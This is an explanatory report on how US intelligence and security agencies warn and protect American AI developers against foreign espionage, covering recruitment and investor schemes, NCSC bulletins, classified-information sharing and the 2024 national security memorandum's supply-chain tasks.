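# How US Intelligence Agencies Protect American AI Developers from Foreign Spies

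## Who protects American AI developers from foreign spies

Several US intelligence, security and law-enforcement agencies share the work of protecting American AI companies from espionage, each with its own legal powers and channels to industry. They practise counterintelligence, which means detecting and stopping spying, theft of secrets and sabotage by foreign powers. During the Cold War, that mostly meant guarding the government's own laboratories, bases and weapons projects, and the contractors that served them. But the most capable AI models come from private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies, known as frontier AI developers, work in commercial data centers, sell the public access to their models and hire from all over the world.

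American AI companies hold the secrets, but intelligence agencies have much of the knowledge about who is trying to steal them. MacIntyre (2024), speaking as executive director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), told a meeting of academics that foreign services now pursue almost any research, data or technology that serves their economic or security goals, including a great deal that is not classified. The government can restrict access to its own documents, but it can usually help protect a company's documents only by warning, advising or bargaining with the company.

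### What foreign services want and how they seek it

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They are an obvious target because anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Newer models soon overtake a stolen one, but knowledge of how a developer trains its models (the code, the choice of data, the record of failed experiments) would help a rival build the next model. A foreign government could also use a developer's plans for buying chips and building data centers to learn how fast the company expects to move.

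*A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, added the firms that design and make chips to the list. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argued that if China cannot buy a technology, it will target the designs, manufacturing knowledge and people behind it. He also pointed to distillation, training one model on another's outputs, which lets a rival gain some of a model's abilities without access to its weights.

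People are also targets. MacIntyre observed that hiring a leading expert can be as good as acquiring the technology, and may be legal. In one case, a biologist at a US scientific agency received an email offering a job in China with a salary of up to $280,000, a housing subsidy and priority school places for children. The biologist reported the email and did not reply.

Most of the ways to get a company's secrets involve ordinary business. *Secure Innovation*, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's collection of advice for young technology companies and their investors, covers seven: insiders, hacking, physical access, international travel, investment, foreign laws that can compel a company to hand over data, and suppliers. Companies often show proprietary information to prospective investors, who can read it and then withdraw.

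Recruitment usually begins with a harmless assignment. In a 2026 video summarised by the law firm Steptoe, Roman Rozhavsky, head of the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, described the current method. An online consulting company, sometimes fronted by an AI-generated persona, offers an employee paid work such as a research paper, then later asks for proprietary or classified information. MacIntyre described a further step, in which the client pays for a trip abroad and the target comes under pressure there. Rozhavsky also warned of foreign workers who take remote jobs at US companies under stolen identities, with accomplices in the United States supplying computers or network connections to hide the workers' locations.

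Spies also still use older methods. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) relayed a New York Times account of a woman who approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a New York gym. She said she came from a small California town near his own, and later suggested lunch near where he was staying. He reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. A member of that team estimated that suspected approaches of this kind had nearly doubled in a year. This is one person's estimate at one company, and the increase could partly reflect staff becoming quicker to report.

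Research ties give a foreign intelligence service a reason to ask technical questions openly. In a case MacIntyre recounted, a graduate student overseas proposed joint work on quantum theory to an adjunct professor in the United States. The student turned out to be funded by an adversary government and enrolled at a university affiliated with its military, and the topic matched one of that military's collection priorities. A single operation may combine several methods. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in June 2026 that China blends hacking, human spying, academic collaboration and commercial investment, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026).

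Many of these approaches break no law until a late stage. Police have little to act on when someone receives a consulting fee, a job offer or a request to collaborate, so much of the protection depends on whether that person recognises that the approach may be part of an espionage attempt.

### Who does what

NCSC has the broadest remit but some of the weakest powers. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 agencies and offices of the US intelligence community. Its legal basis is the Counterintelligence Enhancement Act of 2002, which wrote into law the post of National Counterintelligence Executive, whose job was to set common priorities for agencies that had each run their own counterintelligence. In 2014 the Director of National Intelligence merged the Executive's office with several security offices to form NCSC. The center drafts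 the national counterintelligence strategy, which the president signs. According to MacIntyre's account of its work in early 2024, before staff cuts, it also helped agencies build insider-threat programs (defences against people who misuse authorised access) and worked to reform security clearances and reduce supply-chain risks.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) explains foreign threats to companies and suggests defences, partly through published bulletins. It has no power to investigate suspected spies or compel companies to act, so its guidance leaves the decisions to them. *Secure Innovation*, for example, urges firms to identify their most valuable assets, limit access to them, and reduce the risk "to a level you find acceptable".

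A warning may achieve little when the recipient has commercial reasons to ignore it. In 2012, the House Intelligence Committee warned about network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. The equipment was cheap and did its job, so some carriers, most of them small companies in rural areas, went on buying it, according to a joint report on Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). That warning came from Congress rather than from NCSC, but NCSC's advice has no more legal force.

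The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the lead agency for counterintelligence inside the United States, has the powers that NCSC lacks. It can open a case, interview witnesses, and obtain warrants. It also gives defensive briefings, which are private warnings to a person or company that may be a target. Rozhavsky said the bureau was ready to work with business, and Steptoe's lawyers advised companies to accept the offer. Investigating spies and warning companies can conflict. An investigator who is gathering evidence against an employee may not want the employer to know yet, since a sudden change in the employee's access could reveal the investigation.

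The National Security Agency (NSA) protects the government's most sensitive networks and intercepts foreign communications, so it may learn of an operation before the target notices. Its AI Security Center works with AI companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency outside the intelligence community, warns industry at large about hacking. CISA can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies, but it mostly offers AI developers advice and technical help. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly warned about Chinese distillation of American models, as reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026).

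Under this arrangement, an AI developer may hear from several agencies or from none. Feith told the House Intelligence Committee that Washington has no systematic way to recognise when a private company has become important enough for foreign spies to target. Too often, Feith said, officials find out because the company wins a defence contract, happens to know the right person in government, suffers an intrusion or discovers a disloyal employee. Feith was arguing for a larger government role and did not say how many companies officials had missed. Other witnesses, also former officials, told the committee that agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

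### Cleared contractors and other companies

The government does have a systematic arrangement for cleared contractors, the companies it has approved to handle classified information. A government agency or an existing cleared contractor must sponsor a company for work that requires access to such information, so a company cannot get this status just because it feels threatened. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, then checks the company's ownership and senior managers and oversees its security.

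A cleared company must appoint a security officer, run an insider-threat program and report suspicious contacts, such as unexplained requests for technical details, to DCSA. If it learns of probable espionage or sabotage, it must also tell the FBI. In return it gets inspections, advice and a known point of contact. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, states that in fiscal year 2025 DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews and documented more than 800 security violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities at contractors' facilities. Clearance means that the government checks a company's security, but it evidently does not guarantee that the company is secure.

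The reports also allow DCSA to see patterns that no single firm could. For example, it can notice that a strange résumé sent to one company has also gone to a dozen others. In Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*, a DCSA official named Redding said that about 30,000 suspicious contacts a year yield 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of hostile activity. These reports are used in an annual threat report that shows which technologies and companies may be at risk, and the findings are shared with the wider intelligence community.

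In the annual report that DCSA (2026) released in January, sending résumés was the most common method, at 28 percent of reported attempts to collect information. Approaches to experts, including offers of paid consultation, made up 21 percent, and the use of partnerships and supplier relationships 16 percent. Entities from East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 43 percent of the incidents. This pattern fits what the FBI describes, but the reports come from companies whose staff are trained to spot these contacts, and employees are much less likely to notice and report a quiet network intrusion.

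DCSA's next report, which Targeted News Service dates to September 2026, covers fiscal 2025. According to IANS, the agency identified roughly 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology, up from more than 2,700 in the previous report. Suspicious-contact reports fell from about 32,000 to more than 22,000, so DCSA identified about one incident for every eight reports, up from one for every twelve.

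The reason for this is unclear. Contractors may have stopped sending in trivial contacts, or DCSA may have become better at picking out the serious ones. Employees may also have reported less of everything, in which case the true number of attempts could have risen faster than DCSA's count. Redding's figure of 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports does not match either year's incident total, which suggests that DCSA counts credible reports and incidents differently.

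The figures cover cleared contractors and universities, so they do not measure spying on AI companies. A frontier developer can enter the system by taking on classified contracts, but the duties apply to the classified work and the people cleared for it, not to model weights as such. If a fake consultancy writes to an engineer who does no classified work, the DCSA system does not require the developer to report it. The engineer may tell the company's security team, as the Google engineer did, but it is then largely up to the company whether to report it further.

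Feith proposed that the government offer threat intelligence, a named counterintelligence contact and voluntary security assessments to companies whose technology had become strategically important. Companies would take on stronger obligations only if they received classified information or sensitive contracts. President Trump's AI memorandum of June 5, 2026, known as NSPM-11, also relies on companies' consent. IANS described it as an order to agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, including help with vetting staff.

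### How a warning travels

Even when an agency knows of a threat and wants to warn the target, the information usually has to pass through several steps first. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign intelligence officer reports that a consultancy secretly controlled by the officer's service has begun paying an engineer at an American AI developer. The engineer has promised notes on how the company trains its models.

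Analysts first have to translate the message and judge whether it is genuine, since intelligence officers sometimes exaggerate their successes to their superiors. They then write a report for other agencies. American law treats a US company, like a US citizen, as a "US person" whose privacy the NSA must protect, so the report normally replaces the names of the engineer and the company with general descriptions. The NSA can include the names if readers need them to understand the intelligence, and an FBI agent who needs them can request them and explain why. The FBI doesn't know whom to warn until someone decides to include or release the names.

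The report will also be classified. The US system has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage disclosure could do to national security. Such an intercept would probably be Top Secret and would be held in a restricted compartment open only to people with separate approval. The NSA most needs to protect its ability to read this officer's messages. If the company dismisses the engineer the next morning, the foreign service may work out how the Americans knew and change its communications. The NSA would then be unable to follow every other operation the officer discusses. The agency that collected the intelligence therefore usually keeps some control over who may receive it and how they may use it.

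A 2015 directive from the Director of National Intelligence requires intelligence agencies, with some exceptions, to warn people they learn are in danger of murder, serious injury or kidnapping. The directive does not cover the theft of trade secrets, so officials have to weigh the value of warning about such a theft against the value of the source.

If the agencies decide to share something, they usually write a sanitised version, which is shorter, has a lower classification or none, and leaves out details that could expose the source. At their most cautious, they might say only that foreign intelligence services are using consulting firms to recruit engineers at American AI companies. That is accurate and could go to the whole industry, but it is close to what the FBI has already put in a public video, and it would not help anyone find the engineer. A more useful version would name the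 company and the kind of work at risk. The most useful would name the consultancy, so that the company could search its email for it, but so few people abroad may know the name that using it would reveal the intercept as the source. The agency that owns the intelligence must agree to each added detail, and so must the investigators if the FBI has opened a case.

The last obstacle is that the company's security chief can hear the classified version only with a clearance at the right level, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know the particular fact. Many security chiefs have worked in government, but to hold a clearance in a private job they need an agency or a cleared employer to sponsor it. A new background investigation can take months. DCSA, which conducts most of the government's background investigations, is trying to shorten them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background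 checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reported that the agency was using AI for many small decisions, which were then put before a human. Faster checks would shorten this stage, but not the time agencies spend deciding what to release.

In urgent cases an agency can grant a company's security chief access to classified information for a single briefing. She would probably go to an FBI office and leave without a copy, since an uncleared company has no approved place to keep classified papers. She would know that the threat was real and roughly where to look. But her colleagues who run the access logs have no clearances, and neither do the lawyers who would have to approve a search of an employee's messages, so she could not tell them why she was asking.

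## Published warnings from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) publishes bulletins that a company can share with all its employees, lawyers and investors, unlike a classified briefing. However, the bulletins cannot identify which engineer or consultancy the company's security chief should look into. NCSC can only advise, so much of its influence on AI developers depends on whether they act on general guidance.

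### The 2021 paper on emerging technologies

On October 22, 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, NCSC published a paper on the five technologies it most wanted to protect: AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, semiconductors and autonomous systems. Axios (2021) reported that officials saw China and Russia using both legal and illegal methods to overtake the United States in these fields, and believed the outcome could decide whether the country remained the leading superpower.

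Along with the paper, NCSC began a campaign to warn companies and researchers in the five sectors. NCSC planned to give these industries priority in its outreach and hoped to learn more about the technologies from them, according to SC Media.

The choice of AI has held up well. The government saw the threat to the industry as a whole early, when few people outside the field thought of AI companies as targets for spies. But a company that knows its industry is a target still has to work out how a foreign intelligence service might approach it. NCSC covered some of these methods individually in later publications.

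### Investors who want the technology

NCSC's *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors* (2024) covers investors who use a funding round to obtain a startup's secrets or gain influence over it. It is part of the Safeguarding Our Future series of short bulletins and is also titled *Safeguarding Our Innovation*. NCSC issued it on July 24 with ODNI's economic security office and the investigative services of the Air Force and Navy, according to ODNI's *NCSC and Partners Warn U.S. Emerging Technology Startups About Investment* (2024).

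One example in NCSC's warning is a British firm that agreed to a takeover by an investor in China and began handing over technology in return for part of the price. The investor later dropped the deal, and the firm faced bankruptcy after sharing its intellectual property. In another example, the head of an American startup told Congress in 2023 that some Chinese venture capital firms may pay employees of US startups for technology and then fund competitors in China. His company was suing defendants in China for trade secret theft, so he had a stake in the claim. In both examples, a company had been harmed before NCSC published its warning. NCSC collected such experiences and passed them on to firms that had not yet had them.

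The bulletin lists five possible signs of trouble:

- a complex ownership structure, such as shell companies with no real purpose
- money that passes through intermediaries
- an indirect stake, in which the foreign investor is a limited partner in an American fund
- intrusive requests for data before any investment
- an offer to a struggling company that badly needs cash

NCSC acknowledged that some of these features are routine and legal. Venture funds normally raise their money from limited partners, and many use offshore entities for tax reasons. A founder who turned away every investor with one of these features would have few left, so the features are more useful as reasons to ask questions than as evidence of spying.

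NCSC advised founders to protect their most important assets before they seek money, check who owns and funds an investor, decide in advance what they will not share, and exchange information about threats with federal agencies and other companies. Checking an investor is hard for a small company. A founder can search sanctions lists and ask a fund to name its limited partners, but the fund may decline, and someone secretly acting for a foreign government would lie. Intelligence agencies are better placed to know who the real owner is. The bulletin gives contact details for reporting suspicions to the FBI, military investigators and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews certain foreign deals, but it does not commit anyone to answering a founder's question about a particular investor.

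NCSC also pointed out that a startup could lose government contracts or funding if a hostile investor took a stake in it. Federal agencies that award certain small-business research grants must screen applicants for foreign risk, so a company that depends on these grants has more reason to check its investors than one that sells only to private customers.

### Secure Innovation

In October 2024 the United States published *Secure Innovation* with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. British agencies had developed the campaign, and each country adapted it. Besides the seven routes to a company's secrets, the American version covers everyday management, such as choosing partners, screening staff and planning for a security incident.

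NCSC suggested that a company considering a partnership ask why it is collaborating, who the partner is and what it will share. It also cautioned that a non-disclosure agreement may deter some people and help after an incident, but is unlikely to stop someone who intends harm.

The guidance also lists possible signs that an employee has become a risk, including conflicts at work, declining performance, debt, unexplained wealth, drug or alcohol abuse, and careless handling of sensitive data. Most people who are in debt or in conflict with a manager never steal anything, so the list will mainly identify employees who are having a hard time. NCSC recommended helping the employee with the difficulty, which may also reduce the risk.

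The advice on expanding abroad is more specific. Chinese law allows the country's intelligence agencies to compel organisations to cooperate and gives them no right to refuse. Russia requires communications providers to install equipment that lets its security service monitor traffic. An AI developer could use this information when deciding where to keep copies of its model weights and which foreign companies may host them, though the advice does not make that connection.

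NCSC wrote a separate version for investors. It suggested they ask whether a startup's board discusses security and whether the company has identified its most valuable assets. It also suggested that they consider writing security requirements into the funding agreement, since a startup can't ignore those as easily as it can ignore an NCSC bulletin.

Sharwood (2024), a journalist at The Register, doubted that the campaign would change companies used to moving fast, and wrote that preventing security failures "might take more than PDF checklists". The countries' documents varied widely, although the agencies presented the advice as consistent. Sharwood noted that this was deliberate, because each country had chosen its own approach.

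### Recruiters and pitch competitions

NCSC wrote more directly about AI in *Safeguarding Academia*, a bulletin for universities dated August 25, 2025. The bulletin lists AI among the fields in which China tries to recruit American experts, and says foreign recruiters have poached AI specialists from the US research system. In one case, a South Korean consulting firm that was a front for China's military advertised for American semiconductor experts to work for unnamed clients at more than $300 an hour.

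NCSC noted that joining a foreign talent program is not in itself a crime, although hiding the connection may be. Even a conviction may not keep a researcher's expertise in the United States. In 2021, a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to federal authorities about his ties to a Chinese talent program. In April 2025, after serving his sentence, he took a full-time post at a graduate school in Shenzhen.

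Ten days after the universities bulletin, NCSC and partners including Canada's security intelligence service published *Safeguarding Western Tech Startups*, about contests in which young companies compete for money by pitching their ideas to judges. ODNI's *U.S. and Canadian Intelligence Partners Issue Guidance to Protect Western Tech Startups* (2025) quoted James Cangialosi, then NCSC's acting director, who said such events should be "a nurturing ground for innovation, not a hunting ground".

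Groups linked to the Chinese government have run startup contests in American and Canadian cities for several years. In the contests NCSC described, startups may have to disclose their patents, finances and business strategy to apply. Winners may receive a trip to China, but they may have to set up a company there to get the final prize. In 2024 one Chinese city pressed winners to do so and to hand over banking and passport details.

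Much of the evidence came from the organisers' own publicity. The China Association for Science and Technology, which plays a central role in China's efforts to acquire technology, has received more than 7,400 pitches since 2016 for one annual competition. The figure indicates the scale of the recruitment, but not how many startups lost anything by taking part.

The bulletin's descriptions of past contests give founders a fair idea of what to look for, though it has no separate list of warning signs. NCSC advised founders to find out who runs a contest and how the organisers will use their data, to reveal only what is necessary, and to watch afterwards for copied products or a rise in foreign interest. It also suggested filing for a patent before pitching. That advice makes sense for a new transistor but suits many AI methods less well, because patent offices normally publish applications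 and a developer may prefer to keep its training methods secret.

### People who are not spies in the usual sense

On April 15, 2026, NCSC published a bulletin on what it calls non-traditional collectors. ODNI (2026) defined these as people who obtain technology or proprietary information that helps a foreign government but have no direct relationship with its intelligence service, such as receiving training, assignments or pay from it. They may be students, researchers or business people, may include US citizens, and may not realise what they are doing. According to the bulletin, China and Iran may pressure their citizens abroad to report on their research or identify important American experts, or reward them for doing so.

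This warning is hard for an AI company to act on. Frontier developers employ many researchers from abroad, including from China, and American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. ODNI also described foreign researchers' contributions as valuable. The people it warns about have, by definition, no handler and no payments from a spy agency to discover, so a company has to look for unusual behaviour instead.

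In one of the bulletin's three cases, an engineer at a US company pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets to benefit the Chinese government, after transferring thousands of files on missile detection and related technologies to personal devices. The company and the government may each hold part of the evidence in a case like this. An employer that monitors downloads could have noticed the transfers, but law enforcement discovered that the engineer had also applied to Chinese talent programs with proposals for military technology.

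### How much the bulletins cover AI

None of the 14 bulletins that NCSC lists from 2023 to 2026 mentions AI in its title. Separate bulletins cover the space industry, universities, critical infrastructure and commercial electronic locks.

The texts only partly fill this gap. The 2024 bulletin on investors mentions AI once, as a field that Chinese venture capital has favoured. The bulletin on pitch competitions mentions semiconductors and biomedicine but not AI. The April 2026 bulletin does not mention AI or any AI company in its description of the threat or its three cases, and the web version of *Secure Innovation*'s advice for companies does not mention AI either. *Safeguarding Academia* says more about AI, but it is written for universities and treats AI mainly as a field with experts worth recruiting.

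A fake investor can approach a biotechnology startup and an AI startup with the same story, so it is reasonable for a small agency to write one bulletin for many industries and reach more companies than it would with a separate one for each. General bulletins work less well for threats specific to AI. The two bulletins for startups do not discuss model weights or distillation. A developer could check its investors and restrict its files as NCSC recommended, and someone else could still copy some of its model's abilities through distillation. The government's warning about distillation, which Kelley reported, came from other agencies in September 2026.

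### The same advice at two companies

Some of NCSC's most practical advice is to identify a company's "crown jewels" and restrict access to them. Suppose a startup with 50 employees has trained a model to read medical scans. Its founders could list what a competitor would most want: the weights, the labelled scans and the training code. They could move these to a separate cloud account, open it only to the six engineers who need it, and set an alert for large downloads. If an investor asked to examine the technology, the startup could let them test the model on its own server without handing over a copy.

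This might take a week or two and cost little. It would make theft harder for an outsider, someone posing as an investor, or any of the other 44 employees. It would help less if a foreign service recruited one of the six, since that person would have a legitimate reason to open the files. A company this small may not have anyone with the time or experience to review what the six are doing.

A frontier AI developer would find the same advice familiar but much harder to carry out. It has to run its weights on many machines to serve customers, often in other companies' data centers. Its researchers need to experiment with new models every day. The developer could build systems that let them experiment without downloading the weights, require two people to approve any export, and cap how much data can leave its network. But its knowledge of how to train models would still be spread across documents,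 chat messages and hundreds of people's memories. Dividing that knowledge into compartments would slow the company down, because researchers learn from one another's failed experiments.

OpenAI has reportedly done some of this. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had tightened controls on sensitive information and was vetting staff more closely. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* described physical measures, including fingerprint checks at its offices and computers isolated from outside networks.

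These measures resemble NCSC's advice, but the advice may not have prompted them. OpenAI reportedly sped them up because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, which it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. A competitor's product probably gave OpenAI's managers a more pressing reason to spend money on security than a government bulletin could.

### Briefings and the October 2026 warning

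NCSC could make up for the generality of its bulletins by briefing companies in private. Its 2021 campaign was meant to reach AI firms directly, but the announcement does not record the meetings that followed. NCSC's current resources page lists publications but no dates or attendees for briefings, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether a particular AI developer heard from the center in 2021, in 2025 or at all. Naming the companies might be unwise, since it could help a foreign service work out what officials knew, but NCSC could publish the number of briefings it gave each year without that risk.

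In October 2023 the heads of the Five Eyes domestic security agencies also took their message to the industry in public, at a meeting in Palo Alto, California, that GCSB's *NZSIS and NCSC launch security advice for tech start-ups* called unprecedented. They announced five shared principles for protecting technology companies, which led to *Secure Innovation* a year later. Such a summit is no substitute for telling a company about a threat to its own staff.

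The most prominent recent warning came from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On October 16, 2026, he told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were "realities" and urged companies and government agencies to stay vigilant. EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reported that he linked the warning to a criminal case against a former OpenAI employee, which he said pointed to efforts to overtake or keep up with American AI. Prosecutors allege that the man put a recording device in a conference room used by an OpenAI executive, but they have not charged him with espionage.

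Clayton addressed AI far more plainly than most of NCSC's bulletins had, but he was commenting on a case already before a court, so his remarks were not an early warning. A call for vigilance also gives a company's security chief little to act on. The interview's more practical news may have been about a White House AI task force that Clayton leads. At its first meeting, the day before, the task force had set up three subcommittees, including one on coordinating with private companies over critical infrastructure and another on reporting and response.

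### Whether general warnings help

Published warnings are useful largely because they are cheap. Officials need some weeks to write a bulletin, which can then reach ten thousand companies for almost the same price as ten. NCSC can draw on guilty pleas, testimony and foreign organisers' own websites, so the bulletin exposes no intercept or informant. It may also help the person best placed to stop an operation early. An engineer who has read about front companies that pay generously for consulting is more likely to hesitate when one writes to her, and her employer's monitoring software would probably never detect that message.

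But a frontier developer learns little from the same bulletin. It needs the details that officials leave out to protect their sources. Large developers have begun to hire people with the expertise themselves. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI was hiring from the CIA. A former intelligence officer can judge a suspicious approach better than someone following a checklist can, but loses access to new classified information on joining a company. A 50-person startup is unlikely to have such a person, so it stands to gain more from NCSC's free advice.

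Complaints about general guidance extend beyond NCSC. CSO Online's *ODNI to CISOs on threat assessments* (2026) argued that ODNI's March 2026 annual threat assessment had become less useful to corporate security chiefs, who had long studied it for signs of emerging threats. If so, companies lost some of the wider context for NCSC's bulletins while foreign interest in AI was growing.

Evidence that the warnings prevent theft is much harder to find than evidence that people use them. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that more than 500 organisations had used *Secure Innovation*, but the figure came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which shares NCSC's initials, and referred to the British campaign. It shows that companies wanted the advice, but not whether the advice made them safer. The US NCSC's resources page has no readership figures or evaluation of the bulletins' effect.

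Measuring that effect would be difficult even with better records. A company cannot count the thefts a bulletin prevented, and it may not discover those that still happen. A rise in reports to the FBI after a bulletin could mean that employees were more alert or that spies were more active. NCSC could learn more by sending a bulletin to some startups a few months before others and then testing how many employees in each group report a fake recruiter's message. That would measure whether employees recognise an approach, the skill most of these bulletins are meant to teach.

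Besides publishing advice, Britain has offered to pay part of the cost of a security review for up to 500 young technology companies, according to Cyber Exchange's *The Government launches the Secure Innovation Security Review Scheme* (2025). An approved reviewer examines each company's security, so the founders do not have to work out alone how general advice applies to them. A second visit a year later could also show whether they had fixed the problems.

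## The 2024 order to protect AI developers and map weak points in their supply chain

On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), the first such memorandum on AI. Most of it concerned the government's own use of AI, but in section 3.2 Biden also ordered intelligence agencies to look harder for foreign spies seeking American AI, and to identify where a foreign government could cut off or tamper with the things AI companies depend on.

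Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's research center CSET, wrote after the memorandum came out that AI companies had already been sharing concerns about adversaries targeting their models.

### What Biden promised the companies

Section 3.2 says that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American advances in AI and use them for their own national security. It lists four methods they have used before: research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced hacking. Biden made it US policy to protect the AI intellectual property of companies, universities and civil society, along with the infrastructure behind it, and "as necessary, to provide appropriate Government assistance".

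That wording gave agencies a lot of discretion. Biden did not name an office for companies to contact, set a date for the help to begin, or explain when it would be necessary.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a fact sheet released the same day, made a firmer promise. It said the memorandum directed agencies to give AI developers "the timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information necessary to keep their inventions secure" and made collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against American AI "a top-tier intelligence priority". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called theft and espionage a playbook that adversaries had used "again and again", according to GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI*.

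Neither commitment appears in those terms in section 3.2, where Biden ordered a review of intelligence priorities and described help for companies as a policy without assigning it to a particular agency. The memorandum's classified annex may contain stronger orders. The fact sheet may also describe a cautious text in the most encouraging terms possible.

Section 3.2 did not change the rules on clearances or agencies' control over their own intelligence, so both would have remained obstacles even under a firm order to share information.

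### How intelligence priorities steer collection

The first deadline under section 3.2 was January 22, 2025, 90 days after Biden signed the order. By then, ODNI and the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, were to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes. The changes were meant to help agencies detect and assess foreign intelligence threats to American AI and closely related industries, such as chip design and manufacturing.

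Intelligence agencies never have enough people to collect, translate and analyze everything they could, so the president approves a list of the topics that matter most. Under the White House's *National Security Memorandum on the President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022), senior officials must update that list at least every two years, and ODNI must turn it into the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which agencies can work from. The framework may be the most important administrative tool for managing American intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*.

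A 2021 directive, ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, sets out how intelligence topics are ranked. A senior expert on each topic recommends its rank, and the Director of National Intelligence approves it, though the president and the national security adviser decide the top tier. Agencies then use a common set of codes to link their collection and analysis to the ranked topics. This lets ODNI compare what the agencies produce with what the president asked for, and the results inform the agencies' budgets.

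The rankings change over time. In an essay for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Jennifer Counter recalled that they covered topics such as the Soviet economy and new Soviet fighter jets during the Cold War, then shifted their focus to terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Suppose an NSA team has two backlogs of intercepted messages and only enough translators for one. The first is about a foreign missile program, and the second is about a foreign intelligence service's contacts with consulting firms. If foreign spying on AI companies is a low priority, the team will translate the missile messages. It will miss a message in the second backlog showing that a consultancy is paying an engineer at an American AI developer, and nobody will be able to warn the company.

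There was a good case for including the chip industry in the review. In *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary on the memorandum from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Sam Howell wrote that China had intensified its efforts to acquire chip secrets after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machinery. Several large semiconductor companies had reported unprecedented levels of attempted theft and were spending much more on security. Howell described these reports as anecdotal, and companies that look harder for attempted theft will also detect more of it.

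The review could only produce recommendations, but officials did not have to wait for it. In an emergency, the Director of National Intelligence can raise a topic to the highest priority for up to 180 days at a time, after consulting the national security adviser. So AI companies may have moved up the rankings even if no one finished the review.

### Critical technical artifacts and foreign investors

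Biden's memorandum introduced the term "critical technical artifact" for information, usually specific to one model or a group of related models, that would make it much cheaper for someone other than the developer to recreate, obtain or use the model's capabilities. The White House counted model weights as critical technical artifacts, and in some cases training data and code. It allowed for other kinds of artifact if the technology changed.

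The definition depends on how much money and effort the information would save a rival. The weights of a frontier model clearly qualify. As Bill Drexel wrote in the CNAS commentary, such models take enormous amounts of time, energy and capital to build, but are easy to store, move and steal. A list of the developer's customers would not qualify, even if a competitor wanted it. A researcher's general knowledge of how to train models is harder to classify, because it would save a rival a great deal of money and effort but is not specific to any one model.

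The memorandum's instruction on foreign investment also covered that general knowledge. Biden told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can recommend that the president block a foreign deal, to consider whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to proprietary information about AI. That information included training techniques, improvements to algorithms, advances in hardware and critical technical artifacts. For example, if a foreign fund offered to buy 8 percent of a startup on the condition that it also got a board seat and monthly technical reports, the committee would have reason to ask whether the reports would contain such information.

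The committee had to do this only "as appropriate", and it can review only actual transactions. So it could do nothing about a supposed investor who read a startup's technical documents and then left without investing, one of the dangers NCSC had warned founders about.

The instruction also poorly matched the problem Biden gave as its reason. The memorandum warned of "gray-zone" methods, which *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) described as tactics that do not trigger a clear legal response. Examples included a foreign law that forces a company to store data inside the country, where local authorities can access it, and a demand that a company hand over technology in return for access to a market. A committee that reviews foreign investment in American businesses has little authority over either. Parrish and colleagues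 took the instruction to cover access gained through such demands, but Biden's wording covers only deals that the committee already had the power to review.

### The task of finding critical nodes

ODNI's largest job under section 3.2 was to "identify critical nodes in the AI supply chain" and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The work was due on April 22, 2025, 180 days after Biden signed the order. ODNI had to coordinate with the departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and with other intelligence agencies. All of them then had to take appropriate steps to reduce the risks, and keep doing so.

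Disruption means stopping a supply, for instance by blockading a port or sabotaging a factory. Compromise means the supply continues but is no longer safe, because someone has hidden a flaw in a component or recruited a technician. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Supply Chain Threats* describes adversaries infiltrating trusted suppliers to reach their customers' equipment and information. Disruption is usually obvious within days, but a company may not notice a compromise for years.

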